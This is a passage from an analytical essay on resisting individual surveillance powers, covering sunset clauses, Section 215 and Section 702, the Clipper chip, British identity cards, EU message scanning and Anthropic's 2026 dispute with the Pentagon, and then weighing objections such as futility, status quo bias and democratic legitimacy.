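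Section 215 itself then lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House and the Senate passed different bills to renew it, President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders gave up. The expiry date was essential, because the same disagreement would have left a permanent power in force. It also helped that the intelligence agencies had less to lose by then and Trump's anger at the FBI had given civil libertarians allies in his party. The FBI could still use the authority in investigations already open, and it kept other ways to get records, including grand jury subpoenas. Five years later, Congress had still not revived Section 215.

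Opponents of a permanent power must get a repeal through both houses and past the president. To keep a power that is due to expire, its supporters must pass a renewal the same way. When Congress struggles to pass anything, permanent powers are therefore more likely to survive and temporary ones more likely to lapse. The lawyer's low opinion of Congress is a good reason to want an expiry date on any new power, as the lapse of Section 702 in June also suggests.

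But most of the Patriot Act provisions that were set to expire did not. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions in 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two, Section 215 and a provision on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, lapsed after more than eighteen years.

A temporary power can last a long time even if its renewal is never certain. If it comes up for renewal every five years and has an 80 percent chance of being renewed each time, its average life is 5 / 0.2, or 25 years. At 95 percent, the average is 100 years.

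Two laws from 1798 show how much an expiry date can matter. Congress feared war with France and passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government, and the Alien Enemies Act, which lets a president detain and deport citizens of an enemy country. The Sedition Act expired in 1801. The Alien Enemies Act had no expiry date, and Trump used it in 2025 to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to a gang. However, the Sedition Act would probably not have lasted even without an expiry date, because its opponents won the elections of 1800.

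It also matters who decides on renewal. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and every later president has renewed it. Requiring the legislature's approval is a stronger check. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, just under 19 percent of constitutions in 1979 set a time limit on emergencies and required legislative approval for any extension, compared with 35.9 percent by 2017. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would go further and require a larger majority for each successive extension, so that a shrinking minority could end the emergency. However, *Permanent Emergency* points out that constitutions still give far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they must end.

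### Good measures persist too

Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across policy topics and political leanings. By the same calculation, blocking a power that would have done 10 units of good a year loses 200 units. A campaigner who is unsure whether a power is harmful therefore can't use persistence as a reason to oppose it. Demanding an expiry date may be better, because it gives Congress a chance to learn whether the power works.

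Persistence also makes repairs and structural reforms more valuable. If a warrant rule or a new voting system narrowly wins, it may protect people for decades after its supporters have moved on. The warrant rule is less secure, though, because it would be part of an authority that expires. If Congress restored Section 702 for two years with a warrant rule, supporters would have to defend the rule again when that term ended.

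## What happens when a single expansion is resisted?

The study of close votes found that defeated measures often stay defeated, but it could miss **substitution**, in which a blocked power returns by another route, such as another agency, supplier or law. Finding substitution requires following a dispute for years after the vote or announcement that seemed to settle it.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an NSA-designed chip that would encrypt phone calls, with the government holding a spare key. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between two agencies. During a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key to that conversation, locked with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority to listen could collect both halves of the chip's key, unlock the block and decrypt the call.

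Computer scientists, civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and about 50,000 people signed an early online petition. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked each block with a code only 16 bits long, so a random fake had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. On the version Blaze tested, finding a fake that passed took about 42 minutes. A user who did this could use the government's strong encryption while preventing the government from reading their messages.

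The scheme was voluntary, and officials hoped that federal purchases would make the chip a standard. But the encryption worked only if both people on a call had the chip, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose calls the U.S. government could decrypt. Free encryption software was also spreading. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip, and the project had ended by 1996.

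Officials tried other ways to gain access. New proposals in 1995 and 1996 would have let private companies hold the keys, and the government used its control over encryption exports to press companies to agree. That also failed, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of the export rules. A 1994 law requiring phone companies to build networks that police could tap was more successful, and regulators extended it to broadband in 2005. Documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that worked partly by influencing the design of commercial products.

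So the government recovered some of the access it wanted. But the main result has held for more than thirty years. Congress has never required Americans' encryption to include a key for the police, and ordinary people now use messaging apps whose owners cannot read the messages.

### British identity cards

The Identity Cards Act 2006, passed under Tony Blair, created a national register that was meant to eventually hold fingerprints and other details of most adults in Britain. The NO2ID campaign organised the opposition. In 2005 its supporters used the kind of conditional pledge that Freiman proposed for donors. Each promised to refuse to register and to give £10 to a legal defence fund, but only if 10,000 others did the same. More than 10,000 people signed.

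The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats also opposed the cards. When they formed a government together in 2010 they repealed the act, and early the next year they destroyed the register. Only about 15,000 people had bought a card. It's hard to say how much NO2ID contributed to this, since both parties also disliked the cost and needed to cut spending.

The repeal mainly protected citizens. Most foreign residents from outside Europe still needed biometric permits, and later laws made landlords as well as employers check people's immigration status. In September 2025, almost fifteen years after the repeal, Keir Starmer's government announced a digital identity that people would need in order to prove their right to work.

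Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against the UK's digital ID scheme, making it the second-largest petition on Parliament's record, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). The government dropped the compulsory element in January 2026, and Andy Burnham abandoned the whole scheme when he became prime minister in July. The scheme was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years.

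*UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (AFP, 2026) reported that Burnham's spokesperson said the time and money would go where they were most needed, such as the cost of living. That is a judgment about priorities, so a later government with more money could agree with it and still revive the plan. Employers must also still check every worker's right to work, and Starmer had wanted the digital ID mainly for these checks.

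If the 2006 scheme would have done 10 units of harm a year, as in the earlier examples, a fifteen-year delay prevented 150 units. People who call the 2010 victory a failure because the idea returned are ignoring the harm prevented in those years.

### Scanning private messages in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would let authorities order messaging services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Opponents call it Chat Control. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so a service could comply only by checking messages on people's phones before encrypting them, or by giving up the encryption. Supporters say that scanning already helps police find abusers and that encryption hides the evidence.

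The European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to suspects, with a judge's approval. In the Council, where national governments negotiate, a minority of governments blocked compulsory scanning for years. Campaigners helped keep those governments opposed. In 2025, one Danish programmer built a website that people used to flood their representatives with emails.

In November 2025 EU governments dropped the explicit obligation to scan from their position. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said the new text replaced it with incentives, rewarding or penalising services according to whether they scanned "voluntarily", so that companies would come to treat scanning as a normal part of doing business.

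Voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages needs a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, and that exemption was due to end on 3 April 2026. In March, Parliament rejected the automated assessment of previously unknown material by a single vote, according to Patrick Breyer, a former member who campaigns against the law. The exemption ran out, but the EU adopted a new one in July, so supporters of scanning lost only about three months. The new exemption lasts until April 2028 (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026).

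The permanent law is still unsettled. Leaked papers published by Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, showed the governments and Parliament disagreeing over whether services may choose to scan all their users or must scan only suspects. By late November negotiators had provisionally left out end-to-end encrypted messages. Parliament still insisted on targeted scanning with a judge's permission, and Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reported talk of bypassing its negotiators. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against scanning everyone (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The talks scheduled for 8 December ended without agreement (Lekander, 2026, *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*).

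Opponents have kept compulsory scanning out of EU law for more than four years, but no statute rules it out. The provisional exclusion of encrypted messages will not be binding until both sides agree on a whole law.

### Section 702

The surveillance law that concerns the lawyer replaced a secret programme. After the attacks of 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the NSA intercept some of Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The *New York Times* revealed this in December 2005. Lawsuits and protests followed, and the administration moved the programme under the special surveillance court. Congress then passed a temporary law in 2007 and Section 702 in 2008. The resistance ended the secret programme, but within three years Congress had authorised large-scale collection without individual warrants.

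Opponents still gained something from the exchange, because the surveillance court now had to approve the procedures each year and the law had an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, every renewal since has set a new expiry date, and Congress has made most of its changes to the law during those renewals.

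The 2024 renewal added safeguards but also expanded the government's powers. An amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. CyberScoop reported that supporters of the final law pointed to 56 changes that responded to past abuses, one of which wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into statute. But in testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) complained that the same law had greatly widened the range of companies and organisations that the government could compel to help.

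FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. That is a drop of 94 percent over three years without a warrant rule. The 2024 law can't account for the whole drop, because the FBI had begun to tighten its procedures earlier. Goitein says the FBI failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. Still, the figures suggest that exposure and internal rules can greatly reduce searches, and that a warrant rule adopted now would prevent fewer of them than it would have in 2022.

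In 2026 opponents blocked renewal altogether. Seven Republican senators joined Democrats to stop an extension in early June (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected another by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans voting against it (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). Representative Thomas Massie, one of the 19, said that winning Republican votes would take a warrant requirement.

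Besides privacy, Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence was an issue. McDaniel (2026) reported that even the Republican leader in the Senate said he did not want a "weaponized" director. Some of the votes that blocked the law may therefore have depended on this appointment, and a more acceptable director could win them back.

The authority lapsed the next day, and the campaign group EFF announced a victory. But the surveillance continued under the March certification, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted. The Biden administration had prepared for a lapse in the same way in 2024, when the ACLU accused it of using a secret court to bypass Congress.

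On 6 June two senior Republican senators also asked the Secretary of State to have the intelligence agencies look for other, longer-term ways of watching the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). If Congress does nothing and no substitute appears, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target the surveillance law covers once the certification expires, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on 17 March 2027.

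That would be a large change, and the agencies are pressing hard to avoid it. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) reproduces a statement by the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing Section 702 would increase the risk to American forces. Individual court orders would benefit foreign targets, while the lawyer's clause protects only Americans, so she could reasonably want the clause and oppose ending the programme.

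The November midterm elections improved her prospects. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected "a very different 702" in 2027. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Mark Warner was pushing for the same thing. More than 25 groups objected. If they keep the renewal out of the defence bill, they will delay it by only a few weeks, but a friendlier Congress could then write the terms.

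Opponents still lack one piece of evidence, the court's opinion on the programme. The government missed a legal deadline in September for declassifying it, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). The court's order approving the March certification was still secret in early December.

### Anthropic's contract limits

The newest case began as a dispute over contract terms. In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that barred the use of the company's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept it.

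Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement, writing that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using it for mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, but it also said a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

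The two sides disagreed partly about what the word "lawful" would allow. Agencies could keep a promise to obey the law and still build the mass profiles from purchased data that Ball described. Anthropic meant its ban to prevent such profiles.

About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government usually gives that label to firms it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

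Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had similar red lines and would enforce them partly through technical safeguards. But the contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes. It restricted autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy.

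After widespread criticism, OpenAI said within days that the two sides would add a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using purchased data. The word "intentional" leaves room for dispute. Even so, the first version of OpenAI's agreement might well have remained in place if Anthropic had withdrawn quietly. Anthropic's refusal seems to have improved the replacement agreement without preventing it.

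Anthropic sued in two courts in March, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes with different routes of appeal. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views. A federal judge in California soon blocked the measures, and in August ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the designation under the other statute, with one judge dissenting. The court found "ample support" for the label, and Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

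The label stands and Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts unless a court reverses that second ruling, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Neither case was about whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. Even if Anthropic had won both, the Pentagon could still have bought from another company.

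### How often substitution undid the gain

The five stories contain seven separate contests, since Britain had two and Section 702 had two.

| Contest | What resisters stopped | What took its place | How long the result has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993 | A spare key for the police | Networks built for wiretaps; NSA influence on products | Over 30 years |
| British cards, 2006 | A national identity register | Permits for foreigners; more status checks | Almost 15 years |
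| British digital identity, 2025 | A new national scheme | The existing right-to-work checks | Since July 2026 |
| EU message scanning, 2022 | Compulsory scanning, so far | Voluntary scanning until 2028 | Over 4 years, without a final law |
| Secret NSA programme, exposed in 2005 | Surveillance outside the court | Section 702 | Under 3 years |
| Section 702 renewal, 2026 | The statute | Collection under the March certification | Undecided until 2027 |
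| Anthropic's limits, 2026 | Two uses of Claude | OpenAI's contract | Hours, though OpenAI later tightened its terms |

Officials had another way to pursue their aim in every contest, but not every gain disappeared. In two, the secret NSA programme and Anthropic's limits, the alternative undid most of the gain. In three others, the Clipper case, the British cards and the European dispute, what came back was weaker than what officials had first asked for. The other two are too recent to judge.

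A campaigner can combine the two things that matter, how long a win holds and how much of the power comes back meanwhile:

> Harm prevented = years held × yearly harm × share not replaced

If an expansion would cause 10 units of harm a year, blocking it completely for five years prevents 50 units, and so does blocking it for twenty years while substitutes restore three quarters of the harm. The defeat of the Clipper chip looks good on this measure because it has lasted so long, even on a fairly pessimistic view of how much surveillance capability the NSA recovered by other means.

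### What made some results last

The spread of strong encryption did the most to protect the victory over the Clipper chip. Once millions of people had it, officials who wanted a spare key had to take something away from them rather than add a feature that few would notice. Destroying the British register had a similar but smaller effect, because a later government had to pay to start again. Technology can also weaken such protections, as when police buy tools that break into phones and read messages after the phone has decrypted them.

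Statutes bind every agency and supplier they cover, and they stay in force when officials change. A legislature can still rewrite them, as Congress did in 2024 when it tightened some parts of Section 702 and widened others. A warrant rule could pass in the same bill as a broader power, so the lawyer should read the whole bill.

A court ruling lasts if it rests on a constitution and higher courts do not overturn it. Most rulings against surveillance are narrower. The 2015 judgment against bulk collection of phone records interpreted a statute, so Congress could have authorised the collection soon afterwards by passing a new law. In the Anthropic cases, two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same label within about a month.

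Public refusal is quick and doesn't require a majority, but it works only where the government needs the people who refuse. Suppose four companies could supply a system, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the government will probably find a supplier. With ten companies, the chance that all refuse falls to 11 percent. By contrast, the Clipper chip would have worked only if nearly everyone adopted it, so its opponents could defeat it even though some agencies bought it.

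A company can refuse a contract more easily than a legal order. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with directives issued under the law that preceded Section 702. The surveillance court ordered it to comply, and the government threatened a fine of $250,000 a day. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court kept its power to enforce those directives after the law expired. Companies that hoped to resist Section 702 directives after the June lapse face the same obstacle.

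Expiry dates gave opponents a chance to resist in the European and American disputes, as one had when Section 215 lapsed. But the European exemption returned after three months, so campaigners who rely on expiry dates have to be ready to fight repeatedly.

### Why famous cases mislead

These disputes are poor evidence of how often resistance works, because people remember them for being dramatic. Suppose campaigners resist 100 new powers and block 10, and writers retell 8 of the wins but only 4 of the 90 defeats. Resistance would have succeeded in 67 percent of the 12 retold cases, but in only 10 percent of all cases.

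A sample of famous cases may also err in the other direction and exaggerate how often substitution occurs, because journalists watch a famous victory closely enough to notice substitutes. A town council may quietly drop a camera scheme after two residents object, and nobody writes about it again. Officials may also never propose a power because they expect a fight, and that success for resisters leaves no record.

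A fairer sample would start from proposals rather than outcomes. Researchers would need to:

1. list every proposal of a defined type, such as police use of face recognition, in a set of places and years, before finding out what happened to it;
2. record who opposed each one and how much effort they made, including proposals that nobody opposed;
3. check after a fixed time, such as ten years, whether officials could do the same thing by any route;
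4. compare resisted proposals with unresisted ones that had similar chances at the start.

Comparing similar proposals is the hardest part, because people choose which ones to fight. They may pick the most dangerous proposals, which officials want most, or the weakest, which would have failed anyway. Comparing proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed helps, as in Freitas-Groff's study, but this shows the effect of defeating a proposal rather than of campaigning against it. To measure the effect of campaigning, a funder could list similar local proposals and choose at random which to contest.

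The sample would also have to be large. Suppose resistance lowers the chance that a power is in use ten years later from 70 to 60 percent. Researchers would need about 350 proposals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Congress considers too few similar surveillance powers for this, but American cities and states might consider enough, since many vote on the same few tools.

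Reading laws would not be enough to check for substitutes. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022, and both changes are in the council's records. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the city's police had also been receiving live face-recognition alerts from a private camera network, which a researcher could not have learned from the council's votes.

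## What are the strongest objections to resisting powers one at a time?

After seeing New Orleans police get live face-recognition alerts from a private camera network, someone could reasonably conclude that fighting single powers wastes effort. Other critics fear the opposite, that resisters will win and stop governments from doing things people need. Resistance to a single power can hardly be both useless and dangerously effective in the same case, so the lawyer has to work out which objections apply to her case.

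### Resistance leaves the cause in place

Days after Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) that people were drawing the wrong lesson from the refusal, which they called "primarily posturing". The leading AI models perform about equally well, and users prefer the best one to the second or even the tenth only about six times in ten. The Pentagon could therefore replace Anthropic easily, and it already had dozens of models that anyone can download. A reputation for principle also attracts customers, so the refusal might pay for itself. Sanders and Schneier concluded that no company can block military AI or surveillance for long, and that Americans need to renovate their democratic structures.

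A company that refuses mainly to protect its brand still protects people while it refuses, but it will probably give in once refusing costs more than its reputation is worth. This is a good reason not to rely on companies, but it hardly justifies ignoring single powers, because Sanders and Schneier's own remedies are quite specific. They want laws against military uses of AI that the public finds unacceptable, and stronger legal protections around government procurement. The lawyer's warrant clause is the same kind of measure.

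Work on a single power detracts from structural reform only when both need the same limited time or attention. Anthropic's executives would not otherwise have spent that week reforming Congress. The lawyer might spend her year on structural reform, so the objection has force for her, and her best choice depends on how much she would add to each campaign. Public attention is also limited, and people who applaud a company for refusing may feel that the matter is settled. The experiments on nudges suggest that campaigners can reduce this risk by saying plainly how little one refusal achieves.

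### No limit on a government will hold

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, traces the argument that constitutional limits are futile back to James Madison's worry about mere "parchment barriers". The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Government, Bound or Unbound?*, argues that such barriers might fail partly because a government controls the police and the army, so it has to enforce the limits on itself. Those in power, and the supporters who put them there, also often gain by breaking a limit at other people's expense. De Jasay therefore expects limits to survive only where they forbid things the government doesn't much want to do.

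People often compare a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast while the sirens sang. De Jasay replies that Ulysses had a crew to tie the knots, whereas a government ties its own. He instead compares a constitution to a chastity belt that only causes delay because its wearer can reach the key.

Dario Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Ben Thompson took the comparison literally in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in Stratechery, his newsletter on technology and business. He argued that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, a company that makes it and sets terms for the armed forces is building a rival centre of power, which no government will tolerate. He thought Anthropic had to accept a subservient position, or the government would destroy it or remove Amodei.

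Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, answers that Thompson infers what everyone else should accept from what powerful people will predictably do. A burglary in a neighbourhood full of burglars is predictable but still a crime. Wiblin also doubts that fear of a rival power explains what the government did. Officials who feared private nuclear weapons would have dealt with the whole industry and asked Congress for new laws, but these officials punished one company and offered its competitors looser terms.

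Wiblin's distinction allows the lawyer to condemn a power she can't stop, but it doesn't settle whether she should spend a year trying to stop it. That depends on how well the pessimists predict, and their record so far is mixed. Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts, but nine months after Thompson wrote, the government has neither destroyed the company nor removed Amodei.

De Jasay's critics think he overlooked several things that restrain governments. The law professor Randy Barnett argues that limits on government must be possible because they exist. The American government is far from totalitarian, and Congress has not tried to use all the power that the Supreme Court would probably allow.

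The political scientist Michael Munger thinks rulers can gain by accepting limits. He argues that English kings could borrow cheaply because Parliament and the courts could make them repay, while lenders distrusted the more powerful French kings. De Jasay replied that France could not borrow because long wars had bankrupted it. Whoever is right about France, the US government may also gain by limiting its surveillance. If foreign customers avoid American cloud companies because US agencies can read their data, the government has some reason to accept a limit that outsiders can verify.

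Gaus, in the same exchange, relied on people's moral beliefs to restrain governments. Even young children accept that a teacher may change a conventional rule, but they deny that a teacher can make it right to hurt someone. Gaus thought adults judge governments similarly, and that this was why American attempts to permit torture met so much resistance. De Jasay partly agreed. He said that for about a century and a half, people believed repeated deficits would ruin a country, and this belief restrained governments until Keynes's ideas displaced it.

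The lawyer can use de Jasay's argument to choose better limits. If only the FBI can tell whether agents obey the warrant clause, the clause may hold only as long as the FBI accepts it. Published search figures would let reporters check compliance, and encryption that users control works without the government's cooperation. A limit that only delays a power can also be worth winning. After Britain repealed identity cards, almost fifteen years passed before a government tried to bring them back.

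### Resistance blocks good powers too

People who have defeated several new powers may develop **status quo bias**, an unjustified preference for things as they are, and come to treat the existing powers as the right ones. The present arrangement may be unjust, and a government can't correct it without the power to act.

In Cato Unbound's *Smaller Government Does Not Mean Less Rent-Seeking*, policy writer Brink Lindsey explains why he no longer thinks smaller government is the cure for special interests. Countries that tax and spend more tend to have better economic regulation. That is weak evidence, since rich countries can afford both, but he also gives a historical example. In late nineteenth-century America, the state was too weak to protect people from large companies, which often found it cheaper to bribe judges and local officials than to pay for the injuries and pollution they caused.

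Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, made a related complaint in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He argued that lawyers add procedures to the work of government agencies hoping to make it fair and accountable, but well-organised opponents use them to stop whatever they dislike. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought similar arguments to a wide audience in *Abundance* (2025). One of their examples is California's high-speed railway, which still carries no passengers although voters approved bonds for it in 2008.

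Lindsey and Teles, in *Why the Character of Governance Matters*, describe how this happens with housing. Cities often decide on new buildings one plot at a time, so hearings mostly draw neighbours who would put up with the noise and traffic, and the people who would have lived in the new homes don't come. Each refusal looks reasonable, but together they have made housing in the big coastal cities extremely expensive. The neighbours are usually blocking a private builder rather than a state power, but someone who resists powers one at a time could make the same mistake.

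In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. Anyone who thinks more of something would be bad should ask whether less of it would be good. If they think either change would be bad, they have to explain why the present amount happens to be right. The lawyer passes, because she would also cut back a power the FBI already has. Someone who opposes every new power and defends every old one has more to explain. They can't rely on bad laws being hard to repeal, because good laws that narrowly fail to pass tend not to pass later either.

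A person could still resist every new power, reasoning that most are bad and that people judge them poorly. Suppose a good power brings 20 units of benefit, a bad one does 30 units of harm, and resisting takes no effort and always works. The table shows the total value of the powers a country ends up with from ten proposals.

| Ten proposed powers | Resist all | Resist none | Judge each, right 80% of the time | Judge each, right 60% of the time |
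|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good, 6 bad | 0 | −100 | +28 | −24 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0 | +100 | +116 | +72 |

In the top row, resisting every power is the best policy if people judge correctly less than about 69 percent of the time. In the bottom row, it is always worse than resisting none. So blanket resistance makes sense only for a type of power that has a bad record and effects that are hard to foresee. Secret surveillance fits that description much better than railways do.

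For other powers, the lawyer has to ask what the power is and on what terms the government would hold it. Lindsey and Teles separate the scope of government from its character, and prefer programmes that are simple and open. They contrast Social Security, which collects a tax and sends out pensions, with the tax breaks for private retirement savings, which few Americans understand and mostly help the better-off. The legal scholar Ilya Somin replies that voters can watch only a small part of what a large government does, however simple each part is. If he is right, every added power, even a good one, makes the others slightly harder to supervise.

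In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a strong state and a strong society that keep pace with each other. On this view, a person who resists a badly designed power helps society keep pace with the state. But if society won every such fight, the state would become too weak to protect anyone.

### Resisters overrule elected leaders

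Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, which makes weapons for the US military. Thompson's article quotes him asking, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Luckey points out that even a contract term against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that writes such a term gets a say in military policy although nobody elected it. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he thinks these decisions should stay "in the hands of the people".

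The blogger John Gruber (2026) also sides with elected leaders over defence contractors, but he noticed that Congress was absent from the dispute. While Congress does nothing, "our elected leaders" means the president. The administration had even begun calling the Department of Defense the Department of War, although only Congress can change its legal name.

Anthropic also did not impose its terms on anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* points out that the Pentagon had agreed to them in the original contract. The government could fairly change its mind, and Wiblin accepts that it had reasonable grounds to end the contract and find an easier supplier, but he objects to the punishment. He thinks a democracy has to let people refuse work they think is wrong, which governments like North Korea's do not.

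Wiblin adds that a person can support a way of making decisions and still oppose a particular decision. Someone may think that cities should control zoning and yet fight a mayor who blocks all new housing. He also cites a poll in which Americans favored limits set by AI companies over a free hand for the armed forces by almost two to one. The poll makes it harder to claim that Anthropic defied the public, but it doesn't give Anthropic any authority.

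Luckey's objection and Sanders and Schneier's can't both apply at full strength to the same refusal. If the Pentagon can buy an equally good model elsewhere, Anthropic overrules nobody by refusing to sell. If nobody else can supply one, the refusal is much more than posturing, and an unelected company has a veto over defence policy. So the more effective a company's refusal is, the harder it is to defend as democratic. Ball's advice suits a sole supplier, which can decline to sell until Congress has written the limit into law, and then accept what Congress decides.

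The objection barely applies to the lawyer, because she is asking elected legislators to vote for a clause and has no way to stop the FBI if they vote against it.

### Taking part lends legitimacy to a bad system

The libertarian John Hasnas, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, thinks it is better to stay out of politics. Cato Unbound's *It's Better Not to Play the Game at All* compares politics to the nuclear war game in the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that "The only way to win is not to play."

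Vermeule replied in Cato Unbound (2016) that no one can stay out of politics, because anyone who declines to take part leaves the decisions to people with other values. Hasnas answered in Cato Unbound's *On Getting Out of the Political Business* that this matters only if taking part gives you some chance of winning, and that people who want to leave others alone have none.

Hasnas also thinks that taking part can be wrong even when it changes nothing. If he were conscripted into a firing squad of a hundred people to execute an innocent person, the victim would die whether or not he shot, but he thinks he still shouldn't shoot. He similarly advises his business students to go out of business if nobody in their market can compete without corruption.

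Hasnas's claim about winning is too strong when applied to single powers. Section 215 lapsed and has not been restored, and opponents in Europe have kept compulsory message scanning out of the law for more than four years. He is mainly thinking of the contest to control the state, which is much harder to win.

The firing squad is a better argument, but it applies to only some of what the lawyer might do. Asking Congress for a warrant rule is more like persuading the officer to spare the prisoner than like shooting. But the rule would probably be part of a bill that restores Section 702. If she thinks the whole programme is wrong, helping to pass that bill may be close to shooting, even if it would pass without her. She could argue for the rule and refuse to endorse the bill.

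Hasnas would rather create new ways of doing things faster than officials can regulate them, citing PayPal, Uber and Bitcoin. This approach can also resist a single power. The spread of encryption did more than any vote to make the Clipper chip's defeat last. But technology can also help the state catch up. Thompson, who shares Anthropic's discomfort about surveillance, observes that many supposed safeguards worked only because getting around them took effort, and that AI removes that effort.

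### Some dangers may need a stronger state

A resister may also block a power that turns out to be essential. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

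Bostrom's **vulnerable world hypothesis** is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes or at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population.

Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not remove all the glass and metal, and threats of punishment would not stop everybody. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty.

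Persuading some of these people to change their minds would help surprisingly little. Suppose devastating civilisation takes somewhere between 1 and 1,000,000 willing attackers, and each of the six tenfold ranges is equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers moves that number down by about 0.3 of a range, so the chance of devastation falls by only about 5 percentage points (0.3 / 6).

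Bostrom concludes that stopping a weapon like this could require states to watch everyone all the time. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. He also warns that if states wait for a clear danger, they might have too little time to build it.

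He does not recommend building it now. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also accepts that such surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and he does not decide whether it would be good or bad overall.

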